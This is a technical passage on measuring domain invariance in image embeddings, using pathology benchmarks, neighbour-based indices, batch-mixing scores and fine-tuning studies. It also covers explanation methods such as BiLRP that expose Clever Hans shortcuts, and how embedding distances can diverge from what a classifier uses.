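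The same model can get very different scores on different data. Grisi and colleagues repeated their tests on TCGA, with four cancer types and four medical centres, and on Tolkach-ESCA, with six kinds of oesophageal tissue from three sources. Hibou-L's median rose from −0.44 on Camelyon to 0.04 on TCGA and 0.11 on Tolkach-ESCA. Only one of the 20 models had a negative median on TCGA, and none did on Tolkach-ESCA. The ranking of models was more stable, with correlations of about 0.9 between data sets.

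Part of the difference may come from the classes, since tumour and normal tissue from the same lymph node may be harder to tell apart than several distinct tissues. When the team tested four slide-level models on prostate biopsies, one had a positive median for distinguishing cancer from benign tissue. With six grades instead of two classes, all four medians were negative. The two sets of biopsies also differed in other ways, so the finer labels may not explain the whole change.

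The index also depends on how many candidates of each type there are. In Tolkach-ESCA, each query has two groups of SO candidates (its own tissue from the two other sources) and five groups of OS candidates (the five other tissues from its own source), all of equal size. Neighbours chosen at random would therefore give an index of $2/7 = 0.29$. On Camelyon and TCGA, where the two types have equal numbers of candidates, random neighbours would give 0.5. A score of 0.5 is therefore what chance would give on Camelyon and TCGA, but on Tolkach-ESCA it means that the neighbours include a larger share of SO tiles than chance would give.

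Pre-training can also raise a score, as it did for sketches and CLIP. Midnight-12k trained only on TCGA and had by far the highest median there, 0.40 against 0.16 for the runner-up. To test whether familiar data gave models an advantage, Grisi and colleagues compared TCGA and non-TCGA images of the same oesophageal tissues. For every model, the OS tiles were further away relative to the SO tiles in the TCGA images than in the non-TCGA images. This relative distance grew by a factor of 2.5 for Midnight-12k but only 1.2 for DINOv2-B, which had never trained on pathology images. Midnight-12k still ranked first without the TCGA images, and other models trained on TCGA showed no comparable advantage, so familiarity seems to have widened its lead rather than caused it.

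### Scores that ignore the class

SO and OS counts require a class label for every image, but other scores use only the domain labels. For example, in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, Meseguer, del Amorr and Naranjo (2025) embedded 621 slides of skin tumours from two Spanish hospitals, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE and computed the silhouette score with the hospitals as clusters.

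Of eight models, PLIP separated the hospitals most (a score of 0.686) and KEEP least (0.028), which matched the visible difference between their plots. The scores correlated strongly with the Robustness Index (an absolute correlation of 0.89). Models with higher scores tended to classify the tumours less accurately, but the relationship was loose, and much of it may be due to PLIP, which had the highest score and the lowest accuracy. The scores are calculated from t-SNE coordinates, so the plot's distortions affect them too.

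Biologists met a similar problem earlier in single-cell genomics, where the domain is the batch in which a laboratory processed a group of cells. They developed two widely used measures of how well batches mix:

- **kBET**, the k-nearest-neighbour batch effect test, compares the mix of batches around a cell with the mix in the whole data set. It applies a chi-squared test to many neighbourhoods and reports how often the test finds a significant difference.
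- **LISI**, the local inverse Simpson's index, estimates the effective number of batches near a cell. If the batches have shares $s_1, s_2, \dots$ of the neighbourhood, it equals $1/\sum_b s_b^2$, with closer cells given more weight. Two equally mixed batches give 2, and a single batch gives 1.

In pathology, the hospital would be the batch for both LISI and kBET. In the worked example, eight of the ten neighbours came from the query's hospital and two from elsewhere. With two hospitals of equal size, LISI without its distance weights is $1/(0.8^2 + 0.2^2) = 1.47$. For kBET, the expected count is five from each hospital, so the chi-squared statistic is $3^2/5 + 3^2/5 = 3.6$. This is just below the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the test would not detect a problem. If 16 of 20 neighbours came from the same hospital, the proportions would be identical, but the statistic would be 7.2 and the test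 would reject. A kBET result therefore depends heavily on the neighbourhood size.

A more basic fault is that neither hospital-mixing score uses the class labels. Three simple embeddings show the consequences. Each has two classes and two hospitals with equal numbers of tiles. In the second, the tiles form four tight clusters, with a distance of 50 between classes and 10 between hospitals. The third encodes only the class, but 80% of one hospital's tiles show tumours, compared with 20% of the other's.

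| Embedding | kBET, large neighbourhood | LISI | SO/(SO+OS) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | good mixing | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Class gap 50, hospital gap 10 | poor mixing | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Class only, unequal proportions | poor mixing | 1.47 | 1 | 1 |

(In the second row, the proportion requires a neighbourhood large enough to reach the nearest SO tiles.)

Random positions get the best mixing scores, although they are useless for classification. The scores penalise the third embedding even though it contains no information about the hospital beyond what the class provides. Marginal invariance has the same problem. LISI can also be computed with cell types in place of batches, and researchers often report both versions. The cell-type version would show that the random embedding does not separate the classes. Computing the hospital scores within each class would remove the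 penalty on the third embedding.

The pathology scores can also miss a failure of class-conditional invariance. In the second embedding, the hospitals form completely separate clusters within each class, yet the proportion is perfect and the margin is high. A mixing score computed within each class would detect this separation. Comparing SO with OS measures only whether the class outweighs the hospital, which is a weaker property than invariance.

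Grisi and colleagues note that kBET and LISI are also limited, like the Robustness Index, because they summarise the labels in a neighbourhood rather than the distance between competing groups. Researchers usually report these metrics as a single number for the whole data set, and that average can hide a group of badly mixed cells.

### Training a model to raise its score

Once a score becomes popular, researchers start to train models to improve it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) did this for seven pathology models with a method called SPECTRA. The method uses PLISM, a collection of tissue images with unusually well-matched pairs. PLISM's creators took neighbouring slices of the same block of tissue, stained them in 13 ways and scanned each with seven scanners. Each of the 91 slides provides tiles from the same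 16,278 locations.

At each step, SPECTRA takes tiles from 900 locations under two combinations of stain and scanner. For every tile, it adjusts the network so that the matching tile under the other combination becomes more similar to it and the other 899 become less similar. All the candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the network cannot use these to identify the match. The number of parameters the method changes is less than 5% of the number in the original model.

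PathoROB's index, averaged over three data sets, rose for all seven models. Virchow2 had the smallest gain, from 0.861 to 0.909, and Phikon-v2 had the largest, from 0.470 to 0.836. On Camelyon alone, Phikon-v2 rose from 0.02 to 0.78.

The team also used this index to decide when to stop training. They computed it every 50 steps and kept the earliest version of each model that came within 0.007 of the best score up to the stopping point. They warn that the reported gains are therefore optimistically biased and that the improvement is not an independent finding.

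Most of the change in the neighbourhoods appears to be real. Three separate training runs of each model ended within 0.014 of one another, so choosing the version that happened to score highest could probably add about 0.01 or 0.02. That is a noticeable part of Virchow2's gain but a tiny part of Phikon-v2's. The training images also came from a different collection than PathoROB's, so the network could not have raised the index by memorising the test tiles.

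It is less certain whether SPECTRA makes the models better. It improved every model's average performance at predicting gene activity from tissue images and on a set of slide-level diagnostic tasks. But on a 32-class tissue task built from TCGA, performance fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points across those 20. Four of the seven models also became worse calibrated on average, so their predicted probabilities matched their accuracy less well.

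Accuracy on TCGA may have fallen because the fine-tuning removed a shortcut or because it removed useful biological information. In that archive, the code for a sample's source also identifies the type of cancer, so a model can get answers right by recognising the source. Losing this shortcut would lower accuracy on TCGA without harming real diagnosis. Neither the SPECTRA experiments nor a higher index can distinguish the two explanations.

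*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for ten models, whose average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87 after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, an automatic clustering of Phikon-v2's Camelyon embeddings partly matched the hospitals but did not separate tumour from normal tissue at all. Afterwards, it matched the tissue classes well and the hospitals hardly at all. None of the five hospitals in this test had contributed to the fine-tuning.

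This is good evidence of a change that extends to new hospitals, but it is hard to judge what caused the change. The SPECTRA team points out that, as of September 2026, Filiot and colleagues had not published their training objective, training data or method of forming pairs. Readers therefore can't tell how closely the training resembled the test, or whether the index influenced the choice of final models.

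A training objective can be even closer to what these scores measure. ScanGen, a method by Carloni and colleagues described in the SPECTRA paper, pulls together images of the same specimen from different scanners and pushes apart images of different specimens from the same scanner. If the scanner is the domain, the first group resembles SO pairs and the second includes OS pairs. A higher SO/OS score on the training scanners would then mainly show that the optimisation worked. A network could achieve that score by memorising the training images and still place images from a new scanner badly.

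The index and the margin rank models almost identically, so switching from one neighbour score to the other does not provide an independent check. A fair test needs hospitals that were not used to train models or select checkpoints, and tasks other than retrieval. Models are also harder to tell apart after SPECTRA, because six of the seven scored between 0.888 and 0.909, and the differences between them were not much larger than those between training runs.

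### Retrieving the matching tile

Unlike PACS, PLISM has paired tiles, which also allow a direct test related to paired invariance. SPECTRA took a tile with one combination of stain and scanner and searched 256 tiles with another combination for the one from the same location. Random guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time. Across scanners, the original models found the match for 75% to 98% of tiles, and the fine-tuned models for more than 99%. Across stains, fine-tuning raised the range from 56–83% to 88–93%. Matching across stains is harder partly because the tiles come from neighbouring slices of tissue, which don't contain exactly the same cells.

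The test used the same tissue locations as training, but only combinations with a scanner or stain that the team had held out. High scores therefore show that the matching extends to new ways of preparing and scanning familiar tissue, though they provide less evidence about unfamiliar tissue.

The gallery also has the flaw described earlier, since it contains no tiles with the query's own stain and scanner. If a change of scanner shifts every embedding by the same amount in the same direction, the correct match can still be closer to the query than the other 255 tiles are, even when the shift is large. This may be true of Phikon-v2, which before fine-tuning found the right tile across scanners 86% of the time, although its index on Camelyon was only 0.02. The comparison is rough because the data sets are different, but finding the right tile doesn't guarantee that the two embeddings are nearly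 the same.

As before, adding tiles from other locations with the query's own stain and scanner would make the test much stricter. Researchers could also report the distance between matched tiles as a fraction of the typical distance between tiles from different locations under the same conditions. This would reveal a constant shift that retrieval alone can miss.

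## Neighbours that match for the wrong reason

Even an SO neighbour (same class, other domain) can be close for the wrong reason. Retrieval returns whole images without showing which features made them close. A query and its neighbour usually share many features, and a viewer tends to attribute the match to the one that seems relevant.

### What a matching pair leaves open

Suppose the query is a side-on sketch of a standing cow on blank paper, and its nearest training image is a side-on photograph of a standing cow against a white wall. The two images share the animal's shape, its pose and an empty background, and an embedding that responded to only one of these would still put them close together. The figure would be the same in all three cases, and most viewers would see a match between cows.

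With three shared features, seven combinations could explain the match, and with ten, 1,023 could. A larger gallery can rule some of these out, but only by varying features the researcher has thought of. Suppose the gallery also contains a cow lying in a meadow and a horse standing side-on against a white wall. The shape embedding ranks the cow higher, while the pose and background embeddings rank the horse higher. To separate pose from background, the researcher could add a horse standing side-on in a meadow, which only the pose embedding would place close to the sketch.

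Counting SO and OS neighbours catches some of these false matches. For example, sketched horses also have blank paper behind them, so if background dominated the embedding, the sketched cow would have many OS neighbours. But the counts won't expose a match based on pose if the cows in the collection usually stand side-on and the horses usually gallop, because pose will then produce SO neighbours as reliably as shape does.

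Researchers call a right answer reached for the wrong reason a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that a commission of experts apparently verified the horse's ability. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was responding to the questioner's posture. The paper also mentions an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag.

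### Dividing a similarity score among pairs of features

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced a method called BiLRP for finding which parts of two images make them similar. It starts from the dot product of their embeddings:

$$y(x, x') = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x') = \sum_m \phi_m(x)\, \phi_m(x').$$

Each embedding coordinate $m$ adds one product to the total. A coordinate rarely has an obvious meaning, so BiLRP traces it back to the pixels with an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Researchers usually apply LRP to a classifier's output and display the result as a heat map. For example, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes heat maps for a network that classified faces as smiling or not. The network used a bold watermark as strong evidence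 of a smile and sometimes ignored the mouth completely.

LRP works backwards from the chosen coordinate. At each layer, it divides the relevance of every neuron among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_{jm} = \sum_k \frac{a_j\, \rho(w_{jk})}{\sum_{l} a_l\, \rho(w_{lk})}\, R_{km}.$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the layer above. The function $\rho(w) = w + \gamma \max(w, 0)$ gives extra weight to positive connections, and the researcher chooses $\gamma$ to set how much. At the input, $R_{im}(x)$ is the part of coordinate $m$ that comes from pixel or patch $i$.

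BiLRP does this for every coordinate in both images, then multiplies the results and adds them up:

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_m R_{im}(x)\, R_{i'm}(x').$$

The number $R_{ii'}$ is the joint contribution of patch $i$ in one image and patch $i'$ in the other to the images' similarity score. In networks of rectified linear units without bias terms, these contributions add up exactly to the score, but with biases the sum can differ.

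In a toy example, two pictures of garbage trucks both have the embedding (1, 3), where the first coordinate responds to the truck and the second to a logo in the corner. Their dot product is $1 \times 1 + 3 \times 3 = 10$, of which 9 comes from the logo. The logo's activation is three times as large as the truck's, but it contributes nine times as much because the dot product multiplies the activations. Cosine similarity divides both contributions by the same two lengths, so the logo's share is still 90%.

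Now suppose that in both pictures the wheels supply 0.4 of the truck coordinate and the body supplies 0.6. The contributions are:

| | Wheels, second image | Body, second image | Logo, second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wheels, first image** | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0 |
| **Body, first image** | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0 |
| **Logo, first image** | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The wheels of one truck partly match the body of the other because the embedding combines both parts in a single coordinate.

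The method has to score pairs because a feature's contribution depends on both images. If the second truck had no logo, its embedding would be (1, 0) and the first truck's logo would contribute nothing. A heat map of one image could not show this. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey of similar methods for text, makes the same argument against attributing similarity to single features.

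Eberle and colleagues applied BiLRP to VGG-16, an image classifier, using the last feature layer before its head. For two pictures of birds, the eyes contributed to the match, as a viewer might expect. Two other pictures each contained a large animal, and the researchers expected the similarity to come from those animals. BiLRP instead attributed it to a small white calf at the right of one picture.

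One measure of invariance divides the average similarity of neighbouring video frames by the average similarity of all frames. A high value suggests that the embedding changes little when people and objects move. In one network, the ratio rose from 2.30 in an early layer to 4.00 in the last. In a clip of a corner kick, however, BiLRP attributed a sizeable part of the similarity between frames to the corner flag, which did not move. In a golf clip, it attributed some to a small red object in the grass. Tests that compare two versions of an image have the same weakness, because the embeddings may be nearly the same due to parts of the image that did not change.

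### X-rays, trucks and fish

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed use of BiLRP to look for such false matches. This preprint studied networks pre-trained without class labels for the task in question. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

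One experiment used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical scans and their captions. The team combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with a multi-source GitHub collection of 342 COVID-positive and 193 COVID-negative images. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings reached 88.6% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative images.

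On the GitHub images alone, balanced accuracy was only 75.2%, and the classifier labelled 40% of the negatives (10 of 25) as positive. This didn't show in the overall score because 45 of the 70 negative test images came from the NIH, and the classifier got all of those right. With so few GitHub negatives, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 23% to 59%, but even 23% would be poor for a diagnostic tool.

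BiLRP attributed the similarity between COVID-positive X-rays to text printed on both images. Retrieval would therefore return images with the right diagnosis for a reason unrelated to the lungs. An SO count by source could not have detected this among the positives, because the NIH images included no positives to retrieve.

The problem carried over to the classifier. A linear support vector machine can be written as a weighted sum of similarities to its training images:

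$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x_i) + \theta.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ could have cancelled the effect of the text, but heat maps of the classifier's output suggested that they did not. Text supported negative diagnoses as well as positive ones. In negative images it consistently appeared in the upper right corner, but its style differed between sources. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that this difference is why GitHub negatives often failed to match the mostly NIH negatives in the training set.

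They also coloured a t-SNE plot by source and diagnosis. The clusters reflected the source more than the diagnosis, and the positives overlapped with the GitHub negatives. The plot would have revealed the problem only to someone who had the source labels. BiLRP doesn't need those labels, but a person still has to recognise what the highlighted regions contain.

For the next experiments, the team used ordinary photographs from eight truck classes and sixteen fish classes in ImageNet. They compared CLIP with a network trained on class labels and with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which both train a network to give similar embeddings to different crops and colourings of the same image.

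CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. This is a real version of the cow thought experiment, since different networks can treat the same two images as similar for different reasons. In pictures of fish, all three networks responded to the people holding the fish, with CLIP focusing on faces and the other two on bodies.

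Kauffmann and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each embedding and tested what happened when these features stopped being useful. For the trucks, they added the logo to every test image. For the fish, they separated images with and without people and, in the group with people, rebalanced the classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Pre-training | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people | Fish, no people |
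|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Class labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is convincing. Only CLIP lost more than a point of accuracy when the logo was added, and 55.1% of its errors on the images with logos were other kinds of truck that it labelled garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other networks. When the team removed the ten feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text, CLIP scored 85.0% both with and without the added logo. Even with those maps intact, CLIP lost only 4.5 points, and it was still more accurate than SimCLR when every image had the logo. A shortcut can therefore dominate the similarity of particular pairs while reducing classification accuracy only slightly.

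The fish accuracies are harder to interpret. SimCLR did equally badly on images without people, so people alone can't explain its drop. Barlow Twins fits the explanation better, since it was 5.5 points less accurate on images with people than on images without them. The errors of both networks also point to people as a cause. Both put more than 70% of the images they misclassified into the six classes with the most people, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with class labels.

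Some shared features are too subtle for a viewer to guess. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector of factory defects that measures how far a product photo lies, pixel by pixel, from photos of flawless products. Relevance maps showed that it responded to fine detail unrelated to defects. When the team resized the images with a smoother algorithm, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Blurring the detector's input fully restored its overall performance.

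*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) found that camera and processing settings, some of them imperceptible to people, can easily be recovered from embeddings and can strongly affect predictions of an image's content. Two images could therefore be close partly because they came from the same kind of camera, and looking at the pair would not reveal this.

### How far to trust a relevance map

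A relevance map shows where a feature is but not what it is. If it highlights a cow's flank, the match could depend on colour, texture or outline. If it highlights the area around the cow, the embedding may respond to the empty background or to its contrast with the cow. The map narrows the possible interpretations, but the viewer still has to choose among them.

The map may also fail to reflect how the network works, a problem known as unfaithfulness. Some explanation methods mainly highlight edges or other prominent parts of an image and give similar maps whatever the network's weights are. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, Meijer and Bos (2025) describe a standard check for this, which is to scramble the weights and measure how much the map changes. When they scrambled progressively more layers, the correlation between the original and new maps stayed between −0.27 and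 0.30, so their method did depend on the network. But scrambling only one layer sometimes left the map largely the same, with a correlation as high as 0.92.

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP's faithfulness more directly, on a task with a known answer. They trained a small network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, so a correct explanation should link exactly the digits that match. BiLRP came closer to this than three simpler methods. Its accuracy depended on $\gamma$, and the researchers could choose a good value because they knew the right answer, but no such answer exists for X-rays or photographs. For VGG-16 they used values between 0 and 0.5 depending on the layer, while Kauffmann and colleagues used their software's default LRP settings.

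The published maps also cover only a few pairs, so they have the same sampling problem as a figure with a few queries. A single faithful map can show that a false match exists, but not how common such matches are.

The best evidence for BiLRP is that it has led to predictions that researchers could test by other means. The logo experiment is one example. Eberle and colleagues also compared test images of faces with their most similar training images. In the last feature layer of VGG-16, the similarity came from a few facial features, such as the eyes or nose, while in a middle layer it came from more of the face. They suspected that the last layer had discarded information needed to identify people. Classifiers trained on the two layers supported this. On a data set with 605 people, the middle layer gave 62% accuracy, compared with 19% for the last layer.

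### Editing the query and retrieving again

A simpler check, which needs no relevance map, is to change the suspected feature in the query and search the same gallery again, much as Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. For the sketched cow, the researcher could draw grass behind it. The blank background was probably necessary for the match if the nearest photographs change from cows to horses in meadows, and probably unnecessary if they are still cows.

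The toy embedding shows which neighbours to expect when a logo dominates. The query is again a garbage truck with a logo, at (1, 3), and the scores are dot products.

| Gallery image | Position | Original query (1, 3) | Logo covered (1, 0) | Truck covered (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck with logo | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Minivan with logo | (0, 3) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Garbage truck, no logo | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
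| Minivan, no logo | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original query retrieves a garbage truck first, but a minivan with a logo comes second, well ahead of a garbage truck without a logo. Covering the logo brings both garbage trucks to the top. Covering the truck leaves two images tied for first place, which match the query only in their logos.

The result depends on the choice of distance. By Euclidean distance, the query with its logo covered is 1 unit from the minivan without a logo and 3 units from the garbage truck with one. The minivan now ranks higher because neither it nor the query shows a logo. Covering a feature in the query can therefore create a new false match with an image that also lacks that feature.

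A useful version of the check would include these steps:

1. Name the suspected feature before making any edits, and choose the queries at random from those that have it.
2. Cover the feature in each query, and separately replace it with something plausible, such as clean paintwork in place of a logo.
3. As a control, cover an area of the same size elsewhere in the query.
4. Add the feature to queries of other classes. If a minivan with a pasted logo retrieves garbage trucks, the logo can produce the match.
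5. Search the unchanged gallery each time, and record the rank of the original neighbour and the share of queries that keep a class match.

The control matters because covering any part of an image can move its embedding. If covering the logo removes the class match for 60 of 200 queries and covering another area removes it for 50, the logo matters only slightly more than the other area.

Meijer and Bos's Distance Explainer covers parts of a query automatically, but compares it with one reference image at a time rather than a whole gallery. It hides random parts of the query 1,000 times and measures each version's cosine distance to the fixed reference. It then compares the masks that bring the query closest with those that push it furthest away to map the regions responsible for each effect. For a bee compared with a fly, the wings brought the images closer and the stripes pushed them apart.

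How much of a picture the masks hide can change what the map highlights. Meijer and Bos used CLIP to compare a picture of a car with the caption "a bicycle". The map highlighted the wheels when the masks left at most 10% of the picture visible, and the car's body when they left 20% to 90% visible. Wheels may look like part of a bicycle on their own, but not when they are attached to a car. A researcher who tries only one mask size could miss one of these effects.

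Covering one feature at a time can also miss features that substitute for each other. If the truck and the logo were each enough for a match, covering either one would change nothing. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) address this by hiding many parts together. Their method, FIxLIP, approximates the similarity under each mask as a sum of scores for single parts and for pairs of parts. If either feature is enough, each gets a positive score and the pair gets a negative one, because the second adds nothing once the first is visible.

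FIxLIP gives more weight to masks that leave most of the image visible, since heavily masked images can become unrecognisable and unlike anything in training. It compares an image with a caption rather than with another image. The number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 25,425 with 196 image patches and 30 pieces of text. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the method to a medical network. Another approach, integrated Jacobians, uses the network's derivatives to score each pairing of a word with an image patch. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies it to CLIP.

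Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, edit the embedding instead of masking the image. They train a second network to describe each embedding as a sum of directions, which they call concepts. They then remove a concept from each image's embedding in turn and add the two drops in similarity. In the toy case, removing the logo from either truck lowers the similarity from 10 to 1, so the logo scores 18. The truck scores 2, which gives the same shares as BiLRP.

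Across six networks, the edited embeddings stayed closer to the normal range than the embeddings of masked images. The concept scores also predicted the cosine similarity of new pairs better than a simple gradient-based method, explaining 94% of the variance compared with 74%. This shows that the scores retain most of the information about similarity, but not that a person would recognise each concept. The method also assumes that features combine linearly, so it may miss more abstract similarities.

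In one example, Roberts and colleagues explained why DINOv3, a network pre-trained without labels, treated a striped shirt and a striped blouse as similar. Stripes contributed most to the similarity, but the top five concepts also included one that seemed to represent the contrast between the garment and its background. They suggest removing that concept from the similarity calculation when it isn't wanted. But they identified the concept by looking at the image patches that activated it most, so someone still had to decide what those patches had in common.

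## How distances in the embedding differ from what the classifier uses

A researcher may know which feature made two images close, but the classifier may barely use that feature. Euclidean distance adds up squared differences over all coordinates, so features that vary more affect it more. A linear head multiplies each coordinate by a weight, which can be large for a feature that varies little and zero for one that varies a lot.

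### A cow on the beach

Suppose a network distinguishes cows from horses, and its embedding has two coordinates. The first is 10 for the shape of a cow and −10 for the shape of a horse. The second is 1 for a grass background and −1 for sand. The pictures come from two domains, a grassy farm and a sandy beach. In the training set, every cow is at the farm and every horse is at the beach. The head computes

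$$s = 0.1 \cdot \text{shape} + 3 \cdot \text{background}$$

and predicts "cow" if $s$ is positive and "horse" if it is negative. It classifies every training image correctly.

The query, a cow on the beach, is at (10, −1). It lies 2 units from the training cows and 20 from the training horses, so retrieval returns an SO neighbour (same class, other domain). But the query's score is $1 - 3 = -2$, so the network classifies it as a horse. Replacing grass with sand lowers the score by 6, while replacing a cow with a horse lowers it by only 2. A researcher who looked only at the retrieved neighbour might wrongly conclude that the network recognises cows on any background.

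Now divide the first coordinate by 10 and multiply the second by 10. To compensate, change the head's weights to 1 and 0.3.

| Image | Score | Original embedding | Distance from query | Rescaled embedding | Distance from query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow at the beach (query) | −2 | (10, −1) | – | (1, −10) | – |
| Cow at the farm | 4 | (10, 1) | 2 | (1, 10) | 20 |
| Horse at the beach | −4 | (−10, −1) | 20 | (−1, −10) | 2 |

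The two networks give identical outputs for every image, but the nearest neighbour is now a horse. The cosine distances (0.02 and 1.98) also swap, so the margin that Grisi and colleagues calculate from such distances would fall from 0.98 to −0.98.

The same change is possible in any embedding that feeds a linear head. For any invertible matrix $A$, replace the embedding $z$ with $Az$ and the head's weights $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. The scores stay the same because $WA^{-1}Az = Wz$, but the squared distance between two images becomes

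$$(z_1 - z_2)^\top A^\top A\,(z_1 - z_2).$$

For a single query, a suitable $A$ can make almost any gallery image the nearest one by shrinking the direction from the query to that image. This fails only when a closer gallery image lies on the same line through the query.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried such changes on small trained networks, including a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 68% accuracy. When the matrix stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, the nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of images, but every prediction stayed the same. In a network for handwritten digits, a similar change replaced about 1.6 of each image's ten nearest neighbours on average. Cain reports this as 28%, using an overlap measure that counts both the images that leave the list and those that join it. Many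 of the new neighbours may have had the same class as the old ones. Cain also chose the matrices, so the experiment shows that neighbours can change this much without affecting predictions, but not that training produces such differences in scale.

The opposite error is also possible, where an image's nearest neighbours share its domain but the classification head doesn't use the domain. If the rescaled embedding stays the same but the head gives the background a weight of 0 instead of 0.3, the cow on the beach scores 1 and is classified correctly. Its nearest neighbours are still horses on the same beach.

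### Directions that cannot change the prediction

When the embedding has more coordinates than there are classes, the head ignores many directions that Euclidean distance includes. The prediction depends only on differences between class scores, and with $K$ classes these differences depend on at most $K - 1$ directions in the embedding. For the seven classes of PACS and an embedding with 2,048 coordinates, at least 2,042 directions have no effect on the prediction. For AlexNet, with 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 classes, at least 3,097 directions have no effect.

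The number of directions the classifier ignores doesn't determine their share of the distance, because the embeddings may hardly vary along them. But that share can be large even when every coordinate has a nonzero weight. In the original cow example, the squared distance from the query to a horse is 400, of which only 0.44 lies along the one direction that affects the score.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes several ways to change a network's hidden activations without changing its outputs. One is to add neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing weight. If these neurons responded strongly to drawing style, they would group the images by style without affecting the classification.

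Duplicating a neuron and dividing its outgoing weight between the copies also changes distances without changing the classifier's scores. In the original cow example, 101 copies of the background coordinate, each with a weight of 3/101, would leave every score unchanged. But the squared distance to the training cows would rise from 4 to 404, just above the 400 to the horses, so the nearest neighbour would become a horse. A feature can therefore dominate the distance because many neurons encode it, even if none of them varies much.

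Braun and colleagues also altered a trained digit classifier so that its activations for 1,024 images, displayed together, looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Ordinary training would not produce such a pattern, but the result shows how little the predictions alone constrain the distances between activations.

### Easy features take up more of the distance

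Ordinary training can also make a feature contribute more or less to distances in the embedding than its role in the output would suggest. In the experiments with 32 binary digits described earlier, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, although the network output both with perfect accuracy. Lampinen and colleagues found two main causes of this difference.

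The order of learning is one factor in how much variance each feature explains. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance explained by that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, to compute whether exactly one of two digits is 1, it could check that at least one digit is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". These methods produce different intermediate activations, so the variance involved in computing the feature can be spread over several directions. An easy feature that copies one digit has no such alternatives.

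To test this explanation, the team measured the variance explained by every combination of the four digits behind the hard feature. This closed the gap when the network had learned the hard feature first, but not when it learned both features at the same time, so the two causes together seem to explain most of the difference. Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them.

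The experiments did not measure nearest neighbours, but the variances allow a rough estimate. Let $V$ be the total variance of the embedding, and assume that the two features and everything else contribute independently. The average squared distances between two inputs are then:

| Features the two inputs share | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Both | $0.9V$ |
| Easy only | $1.1V$ |
| Hard only | $2.9V$ |
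| Neither | $3.1V$ |

A wrong value of the easy feature more than triples the squared distance, while a wrong value of the hard feature adds only 22%. So nearly all the nearest neighbours would match the query on the easy feature, but they could often differ from it on the hard one.

A large weight in the head can compensate for a small spread. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the embeddings along the direction for each feature until the network's output changed. The hard feature needed much smaller shifts, and these did not change the output for the easy feature. Like the background in the cow example, the hard feature therefore has little spread but a strong effect on the output.

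t-SNE plots are also biased toward easy features. With one easy feature, t-SNE showed the hard feature somewhat better than a plot of the first two principal components did. As the team added more easy features, the t-SNE plots showed extremely clear clusters for the easy features, and the hard feature became difficult to find. Clusters that match the class are therefore weak evidence that the network does not also compute the domain.

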